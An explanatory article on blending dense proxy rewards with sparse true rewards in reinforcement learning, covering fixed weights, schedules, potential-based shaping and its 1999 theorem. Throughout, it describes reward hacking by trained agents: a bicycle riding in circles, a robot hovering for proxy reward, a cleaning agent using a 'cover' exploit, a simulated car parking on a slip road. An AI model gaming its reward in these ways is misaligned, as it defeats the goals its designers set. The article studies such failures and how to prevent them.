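# Combining dense proxy rewards with sparse true rewards in reinforcement learning

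## Dense proxy rewards, sparse true rewards, and the ways to combine them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In many tasks, the reward that designers care about arrives rarely. For example, a proof turns out right or wrong only at its last line, and a doctor has time to grade only a few of a model's answers. Designers therefore often add a reward that is easier to obtain and arrives all the time, such as the distance left to a goal or the score that another trained model gives to each step of an argument.

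The true reward defines success on the task. A proxy reward is a substitute that is easier to obtain and should track the true reward, but sometimes ranks behaviour wrongly. A reward is dense if it arrives at most steps or on every episode (one complete attempt at the task), and sparse if it arrives at few steps or on few episodes. Training on a sparse true reward alone can be very slow, while training on a dense proxy alone encourages reward hacking, where the agent raises the proxy in ways that leave the true reward unchanged or lower it. The practical problem is how to use both signals without leaving the proxy's errors in the finished agent's behaviour.

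### A robot, a cup and a shelf

Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf. The *state* at each step is all the information the robot can use: its joint angles, the camera image, and whether its fingers are holding something. The *action* is the next motor command. The *policy*, π, is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given state. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's parameters. An episode ends when the cup is standing on the shelf, the cup falls, or 100 steps have passed.

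Let the true reward be 1 if the cup ends up standing on the shelf and 0 otherwise. The *return* adds up the rewards of an episode and counts later ones for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a success at step 100 contributes 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37, to the return from the first step, so a quick placement is worth more than a slow one.

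The *advantage* of an action is how much better it does than the policy's average in that situation. Suppose the arm is holding the cup just above the shelf, where the current policy succeeds 40% of the time. Leaving discounting aside, lowering the cup by a centimetre has an advantage of +0.3 if it raises the chance of success to 70%, and jerking it sideways has an advantage of −0.3 if that cuts the chance to 10%. In symbols, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and V is the expected return from s under the current policy.

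*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same terms to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an episode is one complete answer. Nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1, and the reward is typically zero at every token except the last.

### From reward to update

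Policy-gradient methods, the family that dominates language-model training, let the agent act and then adjust the probability of what it did. An action with a positive advantage becomes more likely and an action with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The change in the parameters follows the average of

A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)

where ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes action a more probable and the advantage supplies the sign and the length of the step. A reward therefore has two routes into a policy. It can change the advantages, or it can change which states the agent visits and so what there is to learn from.

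Nobody knows the advantages exactly, so the algorithm has to estimate them. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older standard method, trains a second network to predict V, and for language models that second network is typically as large as the first. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without it. It samples several answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and compares each score with the rest of the group:

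Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) trained its reasoning models with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per question. GRPO computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1 while the others score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, it gets +3.87 and the others −0.26, so a right answer has a much larger effect on the update when right answers are rare. GRPO gives every token the advantage of the whole answer, even tokens in a mistake that the model later corrected. If all 16 answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

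### Two senses of "sparse"

A true reward can be sparse because it comes only at the end of an episode. The robot finds out at the end of every attempt whether the cup is standing. Exploration makes such a reward hard to learn from. An untrained arm will almost never put a cup on a shelf by accident, and until it does, every return is zero. In reasoning tasks, as Yang and colleagues note, the probability of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the chain. If a model has even odds of getting each of ten steps right, one solution in 1,024 is correct, and a group of 16 answers contains a correct one about 1.5% of the time. With twenty steps, about one solution in a million is correct.

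A sparse reward also makes credit assignment difficult. When the cup lands on the shelf, the single reward of 1 at the end doesn't indicate which of the hundred motor commands helped. The learner has to average over many episodes to distinguish the useful commands from the irrelevant ones. A dense proxy helps with both difficulties, because rewarding every centimetre of progress provides a learning signal even when an attempt fails.

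How badly a learner needs that help depends on where it starts. DeepSeek-AI trained its model R1-Zero without any learned proxy, using only rule-based checks of correctness and formatting, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The untrained model already solved about one problem in six, so at least some groups held right answers from the beginning. The company left out learned reward models for reasoning deliberately, having observed in *DeepSeek-R1* that they are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. Yang and colleagues make the general case: every term that a designer adds to a reward is one more thing for the policy to exploit, and a sparse reward offers less to work with. (A sparse reward has its own weakness. A correct final answer can rest on bad reasoning, and a check of the answer alone will pay for it in full.)

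In the other sense of "sparse", some episodes never receive a true score. Suppose an engineer has to inspect the cup to decide whether it stands safely, and has time to do this for only one episode in ten. The robot may be succeeding often, so exploration need not be the difficulty, but nine tenths of its episodes have no true score. One option is to discard those episodes and run an ordinary algorithm on the rest, which generally makes learning very slow. The alternative is to score every episode with a proxy, such as an automatic check of the camera image.

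By 2016, AI safety researchers had named this problem semi-supervised reinforcement learning, after the branch of machine learning in which only some training examples have labels. They were concerned with oversight, and imagined an office-cleaning robot whose true reward is a detailed human evaluation that is impractical to give every time. The robot would see its reward on a small fraction of episodes but be judged on all of them. It could learn that the absence of visible dirt predicts a good evaluation, and when that prediction fails. Hiding a mess under the rug removes the visible dirt without earning a good evaluation, so a robot trained this way has a reason to avoid it. In one version of the problem, the episodes with rewards are chosen at random, and the researchers suggested 10% of episodes as a simple first experiment. In an active version, the agent asks for rewards where they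 would teach it most.

*Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formalizes a setting in which the agent can evaluate its reward only in a small set of situations but must succeed in a wider set where it has no reward function. This looks harder than random labelling, because a proxy can work well in the labelled situations but fail in the others.

The two kinds of sparsity differ in how much they expose the policy to the proxy's errors. When every episode ends with a true reward, that reward can be used to check the proxy each time. When most episodes have no true reward label, the proxy is the only signal on those episodes, and its errors directly affect the policy update unless the designers use the labelled episodes to correct it. Some tasks have both kinds of sparsity.

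### One objective, seven methods

Write J_true(π) for the true return that a policy earns on average, and J_proxy(π) for its average proxy return. The general objective is

J(π) = J_true(π) + λ · J_proxy(π)

where λ is the blending weight. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points to the mismatch built into any such sum: the agent trains on both terms, but its performance counts only on the true one. Designers have found seven main ways of dealing with that.

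- A fixed sum keeps λ at one value from the first update to the last.
- A schedule changes λ during training, usually by annealing it (lowering it gradually) to zero.
- Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ scores states, a form that leaves the best policies the same by a theorem of 1999.
- Learned weights come from a second optimisation, which adjusts λ, sometimes separately for each state, to raise the true return.
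- Exploration-only methods let a policy trained on the proxy gather experience, from which a separate policy learns to maximise the true reward.
- Constraint methods let the proxy influence the policy only as long as the true return meets a required level.
- Gates use the true verdict to decide where the proxy counts, or how far it can move a score, for instance so that no wrong answer can outscore a right one.

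Only the fixed sum uses the formula exactly as written. In the other methods, λ varies with time, the state or the verdict, or the proxy term is used to train one policy but not another.

Even a constant λ is a poor guide to how much the proxy matters. If every attempt in a batch fails, they all get the same true reward, so the entire update comes from the proxy, even at λ = 0.001. A reward's *effective weight* is the share of the update that comes from it, and GRPO's normalisation can move that share further from λ.

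### How a biased proxy reaches the policy

*Proxy bias in the policy* is the true reward that the finished policy loses because it was trained on the proxy. A proxy can have many errors without causing this loss, as long as they don't affect what the finished policy does. The loss can arise in two different ways, and the cup example illustrates both.

Let the proxy pay 1 for every step in which the robot holds the cup within five centimetres of the shelf, and let the arm get there at step 41 of 100. If the robot sets the cup down at step 45, the episode ends with a true reward of 1 and 5 units of proxy. If it hovers until time runs out, it collects 60 units of proxy and no true reward. Ignoring discounting, placing the cup earns 1 + 5λ and hovering earns 60λ. For any λ above 1/55, about 0.018, hovering is the better policy. The proxy has changed the optimum, and more training will only make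 the robot hover more reliably. (A simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles is the classic real case.)

If we lower λ to 0.01, placing the cup earns 1.05 and hovering earns 0.60, so placing the cup is again the best policy. But early in training, the robot usually drops the cup when it lets go. If a release succeeds with probability p and a dropped cup ends the episode, letting go is worth 0.05 + p, which beats hovering only when p is above 0.55. A robot that succeeds one time in five gets a negative advantage for letting go, so it lets go less and less often. It may never get the practice that would make releasing the cup worthwhile, even though placing the cup is still the best policy.

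To separate the two effects, call π* the best policy for the true reward, π_λ the best policy for the blend, and π̂ the policy that training actually produced. The total shortfall then splits in two:

J_true(π*) − J_true(π̂) = [J_true(π*) − J_true(π_λ)] + [J_true(π_λ) − J_true(π̂)]

The left-hand bracket is the loss from changing the optimum, and it can't be negative. The right-hand bracket is the loss from not reaching the blend's optimum. The proxy may cause only part of this second loss, since training on the sparse true reward alone might also have fallen short, often by more. The second loss can be negative, because a half-trained policy does better than a fully trained one if the blend's optimum is bad enough. Yang and colleagues describe a related proof for methods that use a proxy to steer a model's answers when the model is used, where true performance first improves and then declines.

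It can be hard to tell whether an agent falls short on the true reward because its training reward misdirects it or because it needs more training. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) reports a small example from a simulated cleaning task. An agent trained for 500 episodes on the proxy alone finished with a proxy reward of 23 and a true reward of 0 out of a possible 4. It used the environment's exploit, a "cover" action, twice and delivered nothing. A constrained agent trained for 800 episodes also scored 23 on the proxy, but it earned a true reward of 2 and never used the exploit. The proxy reward alone would not have distinguished the two agents. The constrained agent missed the other 2 points because some dirt was still unresolved when its 40 steps ran out, and the scores alone don't show which of the two causes was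 responsible.

The same distinction limits what a guarantee about optima is worth. A proof that shaping preserves the best policies, as Bahrpeyma stresses, does not determine how a learner behaves in finite time, or show that the shaping helps at all. A judgement about a real training run has to rest on what happened in the run, which comes down to five questions:

1. What was the proxy reward?
2. What was the true reward, and was it sparse within episodes or across them?
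3. How did the designers combine the two?
4. How much effective weight did each reward have as training went on?
5. What proxy bias remained in the finished policy?

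## Adding the two rewards with a fixed weight, and the bicycle that rode in circles

The simplest way to combine two rewards is to choose λ once and keep it fixed. The best-known failure of this method involves a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program on two tasks at once, keeping the bicycle upright and riding it to a particular place.

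The agent needed no proxy reward to learn to balance, because an untrained rider falls within seconds and so even a sparse true reward arrives often. Randløv (1998) described this stage for a general readership in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Danish for "How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). At each step the agent received the bicycle's lean, how fast the lean was changing, and the angle and speed of the handlebars. It chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight. Its only reward was a punishment when the bicycle fell over. In one run, none of the first 151 attempts got further than 7 metres. On average, the agents fell about 500 times before they learned to balance, and Randløv stopped the training once an agent could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

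Reaching the goal was harder. It lay 1,000 metres from the start (Weyrer, Manzl and colleagues, 2026, *Path following and stabilization of a bicycle model*), and a bicycle that wanders at random will almost never find it. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore added a dense reward for driving towards the goal. In their first experiments they did not punish driving away from it, and the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It collected reward on the half of each lap when it was heading towards the goal and lost none on the other half. They fixed this by also punishing the agent for driving away.

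Some simplified arithmetic shows why the repair works. Suppose the agent earns one unit for each metre it gains on the goal, and rides a circle of 30 metres radius. Each lap gains 60 metres and then gives them back for free, so 17 laps earn more progress reward than the whole trip to the goal. If every lost metre costs one unit, a lap earns nothing. (A theorem of 1999 turned this repair into a general rule.)

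The same arithmetic suggests that the incentive only partly explains the circling. A lap is about 188 metres long, so circling earns roughly a third as much reward per metre as riding straight at the goal. It earns more in the long run only because it never ends. Ignoring the reward for arriving, circling beats riding to the goal only if a reward 1,000 metres away keeps more than about 68% of its value after discounting. With γ = 0.99, a reward falls below that level after 39 steps, and a kilometre on a bicycle takes far more steps than that. So circling may not have been the best policy even under the faulty reward. Randløv and Alstrøm noted that circles of a certain radius are physically very stable on a bicycle, which would explain the behaviour. A half-trained agent could find these circles easily and collect reward by staying in them.

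The goal reward's effective weight was zero until the agent first reached the goal. How much the agent needed the proxy also depended on the algorithm. About twenty years later, other researchers used newer methods to train a single agent to balance a model bicycle and steer it to a target without shaping.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes a later, similar case, in which an agent steering a boat in a video game learned to go around in circles hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race. The agent was trained on the game's score alone, and OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of evaluative feedback might have prevented the behaviour. How much feedback would be enough depends on how the two rewards add up.

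### A bound on the harm

Suppose training works perfectly and finds π_λ, the best policy for the blended reward. By definition, no other policy has a higher blended return, and that includes π*, the best policy for the true reward:

J_true(π_λ) + λ · J_proxy(π_λ) ≥ J_true(π*) + λ · J_proxy(π*)

Moving the true returns to one side and the proxy returns to the other gives

J_true(π*) − J_true(π_λ) ≤ λ · [J_proxy(π_λ) − J_proxy(π*)]

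The left side is the true return lost by changing the optimum. It is at most λ times the extra proxy return that π_λ collects compared with π*. If π_λ collects no extra proxy return, it loses no true return, however many errors the proxy contains.

In the cup example, hovering near the shelf earned 60 units of proxy reward and placing the cup earned 5, so the loss of true reward is at most 55λ. At λ = 1/55, hovering and placing the cup earn the same combined reward, and the bound is 1, which equals the true reward the robot loses by hovering. At λ = 0.1, the bound is 5.5, which is correct but useless because the robot can lose at most 1 unit.

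A designer usually doesn't know how much proxy return π* would collect. But if proxy returns always lie between 0 and some maximum B, the loss is at most λB. Using this bound to guarantee a small loss can require a very small weight. For example, if the proxy reward ranges from 0 to 1 at each step and γ = 0.99, then B = 100, so guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.05 requires a λ of at most 0.0005. With plain policy-gradient updates, the help from the proxy shrinks in proportion to λ.

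The bound also leaves out a good deal. It concerns the best policy for the blend, and real training stops somewhere else. If the trained policy's blended return falls short of the best possible one by ε, the bound becomes

loss ≤ λ · (extra proxy return of the trained policy) + ε

and nothing limits ε. The proxy can even make ε larger, as with the robot that stopped letting go of the cup before it had learned to do so safely.

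Missing labels also change the relative weight of the two rewards. Suppose a random tenth of episodes get a true score and the designers count the true reward as zero on the rest. The average objective is then 0.1 · J_true + λ · J_proxy, which ranks policies in the same way as J_true + 10λ · J_proxy. If the designers chose λ as though every episode had a true score, the proxy gets ten times the relative weight they intended.

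### When circling beats the goal

A small example with discounting shows how the threshold moves. Let γ = 0.95, and number the steps from 0, so that a reward at step t counts for 0.95ᵗ of its face value. The agent can choose between two policies:

- It can circle for ever and collect a proxy reward of 1 at steps 4, 8, 12 and so on. This is worth 0.95⁴ / (1 − 0.95⁴), or about 4.39, in proxy return and nothing in true return.
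- It can ride to the goal, where it receives a true reward of 10 at step 20 and the episode ends. The true return is 10 × 0.95²⁰, or about 3.59. On the way it collects proxy rewards at steps 4 and 8, worth about 1.48.

Circling has the higher blended return when 4.39λ > 3.59 + 1.48λ, which means λ must exceed about 1.23. At λ = 1, riding to the goal returns 5.06 and circling returns 4.39, so a fully trained agent rides to the goal.

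Now suppose the agent is still learning, and only half of its attempts at the goal succeed. Failed attempts still collect the two proxy rewards but earn no true reward, so an attempt is worth 1.79 + 1.48λ on average, and the threshold drops by half, to about 0.62. At λ = 1 an attempt is worth only 3.27, so circling earns more.

In general, the threshold for λ is 1.23 times the success rate. At λ = 1, going for the goal is the better choice only if the agent succeeds on more than about 81% of its attempts. If it starts at 50%, its updates push it towards circling, just as the unskilled robot learned to hover with the cup. A designer who tests λ only on a policy that already works would miss this problem.

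Raising the discount factor γ to 0.99 makes the endless stream of proxy rewards worth about 24.4, while the goal's true return rises only to 8.18, so the threshold for a perfectly reliable agent falls from 1.23 to about 0.36. A designer who raises γ to increase the value of a distant goal therefore also increases the value of riding in circles.

### Compromises that no weight selects

So far the ideal has been a policy unaffected by the proxy's mistakes. Sometimes, though, designers want a compromise between two rewards, such as a check of the final answer and a score for the written steps. A weighted sum may not produce the compromise they want.

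Suppose a model can follow one of three deterministic policies, meaning policies that never choose at random:

| Policy | True return | Proxy return | Blended return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10 + λ |
| B | 1 | 10 | 1 + 10λ |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 + 5λ |

C is a reasonable compromise, and neither A nor B is better than it on both counts. But C beats A only when λ is above 1.25, and it beats B only when λ is below 0.8. No value of λ meets both conditions, so C never has the highest weighted sum.

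We can see why by plotting the policies on a graph, with true return on one axis and proxy return on the other. Maximising a weighted sum is like sliding a straight line outwards until it touches the last point, with λ setting the line's slope. C sits in a dent between A and B, so it is never the last point the line touches, whatever the value of λ.

An agent that tosses a coin at the start of each episode to choose between A and B averages 5.5 on both rewards, which is better than C, so the limitation applies when only deterministic policies are allowed. The coin toss may not help the designers, though, because half of its episodes still earn a true return of only 1. The weighted sum doesn't single out that mixture either, because at λ = 1, A, B and every mixture of the two score 11. Maximising the true return under the constraint that the proxy return is at least 5 does select C from the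 table.

This also makes tuning awkward. The best policy in the table has a true return of 10 at λ = 0.99 and 1 at λ = 1.01, so a designer raising λ sees no gradual decline before the drop.

### Sudden drops as agents get better

Behaviour can also change abruptly when the reward stays the same but the agent becomes more capable. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxies, trained agents on each one alone, and scored the agents on the true reward. They varied the agents' ability by changing the number of network parameters by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand, depending on the setting.

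Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but with five of the nine proxies they earned less true reward. In four of those five, the true reward fell abruptly once the networks reached a certain size.

In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true reward favoured short average journey times, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other cars a little. Agents with larger networks parked the car on the slip road. The many cars on the motorway then didn't have to slow down, so the average speed rose. But the parked car made no progress, so the average journey took longer.

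Checking whether the proxy and true rewards were correlated might not have warned a designer that the agent would exploit the proxy. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 episodes per policy and usually found it strongly positive, even in settings where the agent went on to exploit the proxy. Of the four settings they checked, only the merging task with average speed as its proxy had a negative correlation. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector they reported results for did at best slightly better than guessing on at least one task.

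In most of these experiments the proxy replaced the true reward, which corresponds to a blend with a very large λ. But four of the nine proxies had the same terms as the true reward, with one weight wrong. Each of these is a fixed blend, because it equals the true reward plus a fixed multiple of the badly weighted term. The results for these four were milder. Larger networks earned less true reward than smaller ones in only one of them, where the proxy punished lane changes too lightly.

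The Riverraid case shows why that is slightly less reassuring than it sounds. Its proxy punished jerky movement too lightly, and larger networks did no worse on the true reward. But when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer, the true reward rose and then fell, as can happen when an agent gets closer to a bad optimum. The networks were also very small by current standards (some of the trusted ones had hidden layers of only 16 units), so the sizes at which behaviour changed are only of historical interest.

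### The case for a tuned fixed sum

Despite these problems, a fixed sum is simple to use, since it adds only one number, λ, to an ordinary training run and needs no second policy or constraint. The designer can choose λ by training at several values, including zero, and keeping the policy with the highest measured true return. Apart from measurement noise, that policy can't be worse than the one trained on the true reward alone. Although the sum may be biased in theory, it is the better choice when it produces a policy that reaches the goal and training on the true reward alone does not.

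Testing each value requires a full training run. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) say this kind of search is common practice but often computationally infeasible to repeat for every task. They add that the best trade-off can change as the agent improves, which is also the difficulty in the circling example.

Careful design can partly replace a search for the weights. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) uses a weighted sum of reward terms for driving, staying on the track and standing still in the target zone. It sets the weights so that standing in the target zone always gives more reward per step than driving. Because every episode has a fixed length, a robot that arrives earlier receives this higher reward for more steps. In the circling example, by contrast, reaching the goal gives a single reward and ends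 all further reward.

This protection weakens as the true reward gets further away. With the robot's γ of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its undiscounted value, and the designers rely on the dense driving reward to guide the robot over long stretches. The choice of weights removes the incentive to keep driving just to collect the driving reward, but that reward still has to lead the robot toward the true reward.

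Another option is to make the dense terms hard to exploit. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026) trains simulated cars by having them drive among copies of themselves. A car always receives 0.25 for reaching a waypoint, and at every step it also receives a reward or penalty based on its position in the road. Even when this dense term has its highest weight, a car in the perfect position would need about 1,200 steps to earn as much as it gets from one waypoint, while a car one metre off loses that much in about 100 steps. The dense term therefore works mostly as a penalty for bad driving, and a car gains very little by collecting it.

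Sisask et al. draw each car's weight on that term at random from a range, and other recent driving work does something similar. In *SHRED* (2026), which trains simulated cars, cyclists and pedestrians, the weight on reaching the goal stays at 1 while most of the other weights change from episode to episode. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also varies the weights across agents during training, gives them to the policy as an input, and fixes one setting when the policy is deployed. A single training run can then produce behaviour for many blends, and designers could compare their true returns without retraining. The policy is still trained to maximize the weighted sum at each setting, so if a proxy rewards circling at a given weight, varying the weights during training doesn't change that.

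## Potential-based shaping and the 1999 theorem

Randløv and Alstrøm stopped their bicycle from circling by also punishing it for driving away from the goal. A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards a designer can add to any task without changing its best policies. All of them have the same form. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and on each step from s to s′ adds

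F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the true reward. The potential can be the negative of the distance to a goal, a count of completed subgoals, or simply a bad guess. The theorem has two halves:

- Sufficiency: if F has this form, the shaped task and the original task have the same optimal policies.
- Necessity: if F does not have this form, there is some environment and some true reward for which every optimal policy of the shaped task is suboptimal in the original one.

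### Why the shaping cancels

Call the states of an episode s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Over three steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it drops out. Over T steps, the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the episode goes on for ever, γᵀ shrinks to zero and takes the first term with it (as long as the potentials are bounded). If the episode ends in a state with a potential of zero, the first term is zero too. In both cases

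shaped return = true return − Φ(s₀)

The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy loses the same amount. Shaping therefore preserves the ranking of all policies and the gaps between them. A policy that falls 0.2 short of the best on the shaped reward also falls 0.2 short on the true reward.

In the discounted circling example, circling forever returned more than riding to the goal once λ exceeded 1.23. If the designer replaces that proxy with λ times a potential-based reward, circling returns −λΦ(s₀) and riding to the goal returns 3.59 − λΦ(s₀). Riding to the goal therefore returns 3.59 more at every λ, so the designer no longer has to keep λ below a threshold. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates the cancellation with a cycle of states whose potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9. Without discounting, the shaping rewards over one lap are 3, 3,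 3 and −9, which sum to 0.

The γ in the formula also matters. Suppose the robot's potential is 1 when it holds the cup near the shelf and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.99. The robot gets a shaping reward of 0.99 for arriving near the shelf and −0.01 for each further step it hovers there. If it hovers forever, the discounted penalties exactly cancel the reward for arriving. If the designer leaves out the γ and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), hovering has no penalty, so the robot keeps its arrival reward for as long as it stays.

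The same sum works from any state, so shaping lowers both Q(s, a) and V(s) by Φ(s) and leaves the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), unchanged. If an algorithm used the exact advantages, potential-based shaping would have no effect on its updates. Shaping can help only because real algorithms have to estimate the advantages, and a good potential brings information about distant rewards into those estimates sooner.

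Potential-based shaping has no effect in GRPO when each answer is scored by its total reward, γ = 1, and the potential is zero at the end. Every answer to the same prompt then receives the same extra −Φ(s₀), and subtracting the group's mean removes it. The shaping can affect training only if advantages are calculated step by step.

### What "necessary" means

The necessity half of the theorem means only that, for any proxy that is not potential-based, there is some environment in which adding it does harm. The same proxy can leave the best policy unchanged in other tasks. With λ = 0.01, for example, the proxy that rewarded the robot for hovering was not potential-based, yet placing the cup was still the best policy. Ng and colleagues write that other transformations may produce suboptimal policies unless we make further assumptions about the task. *Inverse RL*, a set of course notes, likewise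 assumes that the environment's dynamics can be anything.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that adding a constant bonus c to every reward is the same as using the constant potential c/(γ − 1). The bonus therefore does not change the optimal policy in a task that never ends. But if the agent can end the task early, a positive bonus gives it a reason to continue, and a negative one gives it a reason to stop.

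So a designer may be able to use a proxy outside the permitted form if they know the environment well, but otherwise they can rely only on this form.

### Endings and changing potentials

The proof requires the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) to be zero, which in a finite episode happens only if the last state has zero potential. Müller and Kudenko stress that this requirement also applies when a time limit cuts the episode off.

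Suppose the potential near the shelf is 2 and the robot hovers there until its 100 steps run out. If the final potential is not reset to zero, the robot keeps a shaping return of 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 2, or about 0.73. Placing the cup at step 45 earns a true return of 0.99⁴⁴, or about 0.64, and no leftover shaping if the finished state has a potential of zero. Hovering is then the better policy, even though the shaping term has the same form as the one in the theorem. Setting the potential to zero at the time limit subtracts 2 from the robot's reward on its last step, so hovering earns nothing again.

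Designers also change potentials during training, for instance when they learn them from data. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee survives if the shaping term uses each potential as it stood when the agent was in that state:

F = γΦ_{t+1}(s′) − Φ_t(s)

With this indexing, the agent loses on leaving a state exactly the reward it gained on arriving. Suppose instead that the program uses the newest potential for both states. The robot arrives near the shelf when the potential there is 1, the designers' model then lowers it to 0.4, and the robot leaves. Ignoring discounting, the robot gained 1 and lost 0.4, so it has a net gain of 0.6 from visiting the shelf at the right time.

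Stored experience can cause the same mismatch. Many algorithms keep past steps in a *replay buffer* and train on them repeatedly. If the stored rewards already include shaping, one step's shaping may come from an older version of the potential than the next step's. The program can avoid this by storing only the true reward and recalculating the shaping each time it uses a step. Bahrpeyma lists replay buffers and reward normalisation among the features of modern training that complicate the guarantees. Clipping rewards can break them. If a program limits every reward to between −1 and 1, Klassen's cycle gives a reward of 1 three times and −1 once, so each lap yields a net reward of 2.

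### When the weight can change

A designer may want strong shaping early in training and weaker shaping later. Let β be the weight on the shaping term. If β stays constant within each episode and the last potential is zero, an episode's shaping adds up to −βΦ(s₀). This sum is the same for every policy, so the guarantee holds at every value of β, and the designer can change β freely between episodes.

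If β changes during an episode, the weighted sum is

−β₀Φ(s₀) + γ(β₀ − β₁)Φ(s₁) + γ²(β₁ − β₂)Φ(s₂) + …

The terms after the first depend on the states the agent visits. When β is falling, they reward the agent for being in high-potential states. Treating β_tΦ as a single changing potential, with the shaping reward γβ_{t+1}Φ(s′) − β_tΦ(s), restores the cancellation.

Yang (2026), in *PhysEDA*, used a falling weight to train a program that places capacitors on a chip. The capacitors steady the chip's power supply. The true reward comes from an electrical simulator, which gives a score only after the program has placed all of them. On the larger of two grids, 25 squares by 25, that takes 101 decisions. Yang's potential is higher when capacitors sit near the point where the simulator measures the supply, and lower when they crowd together. Its weight follows a cosine curve over 200 epochs (rounds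 of training):

β = ½[1 + cos(π × epoch / 200)]

β is about 0.85 at epoch 50, 0.5 at epoch 100, 0.15 at epoch 150 and 0 at the end. The timing of this schedule is safe because β depends on the training step and so stays constant while the program places capacitors on one chip.

Yang's potential is not zero for a finished layout, so the shaping can change which policy is best. With γ = 1, the shaping adds up to β[Φ(final layout) − Φ(empty chip)], which depends on the final layout a policy chooses. Yang argues that the best policy is unchanged because two episodes with the same first and last states get the same correction, but choosing the final layout is the whole task. At epoch 100, the program was being trained on the true score plus half the potential of its layout, which is an ordinary weighted sum of a true reward and a proxy. Only reducing β to zero removes the potential from the objective,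 and this does not depend on the theorem.

The shaping helped in practice. On the large grid, where lower scores are better, it improved the simulator's score from −10.53 to −13.34 with an existing network design and from −15.70 to −17.40 with Yang's own. These are true scores, not proxy rewards, though Yang reports results from only one random seed. Yang doesn't measure how much bias remained. The version Yang kept was the one that did best on validation chips, and it may have been saved before β reached zero.

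Shaping did not improve every algorithm. On a second task, arranging large blocks on a chip to keep the wiring short, layouts from GRPO with shaping needed about 0.5% more wire than those from GRPO without it. A variant that used the potential to adjust action probabilities directly did better than either, but the theorem doesn't cover this variant because it left the reward unchanged.

### A method for any reward, and its flaw

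Advice often comes in a form that doesn't fit a potential. A person may want to reward moving right or down in a grid without scoring every square. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) proposed a way to turn any such reward into a potential automatically.

Harutyunyan et al. (2015) used an agent that learns two value functions at once. One is the usual estimate of future reward. The other, Φ(s, a), estimates the future total of the advice reward with its sign reversed, and the agent uses Φ as the shaping potential while still learning it. Once Φ has converged, the shaping reward equals the original advice on average. They argued that the best policy would stay the same if Φ started at zero.

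In early tests on a 20-by-20 grid, an agent that received the advice as a plain extra reward got worse with time, because it found a loop it could repeat for endless reward. An agent using the new method learned faster than one without advice. On a pole-balancing task with a limit of 10,000 steps, the agent using the new method averaged 9,982 steps by the end of training, compared with 5,115 without advice.

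There is reason to doubt this, though. If the shaping reward ends up equal to the advice on average, the agent ultimately maximises a fixed sum of the true reward and the advice, which can change the best policy.

In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the mistake in the proof. Because this potential depends on the action as well as the state, the shaping leaves −Φ(s, a) in the value of each action, and the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before comparing actions. The 2015 proof used the initial value of Φ, which was zero, so there seemed to be nothing to add. It should have used the current value, which is not zero once learning has begun.

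They tested this on a grid of four squares, with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. The 2015 method never settled on the best route, even with more exploration, but an agent that added back the current Φ did. The earlier experiments had used only helpful advice, so they couldn't have exposed the problem.

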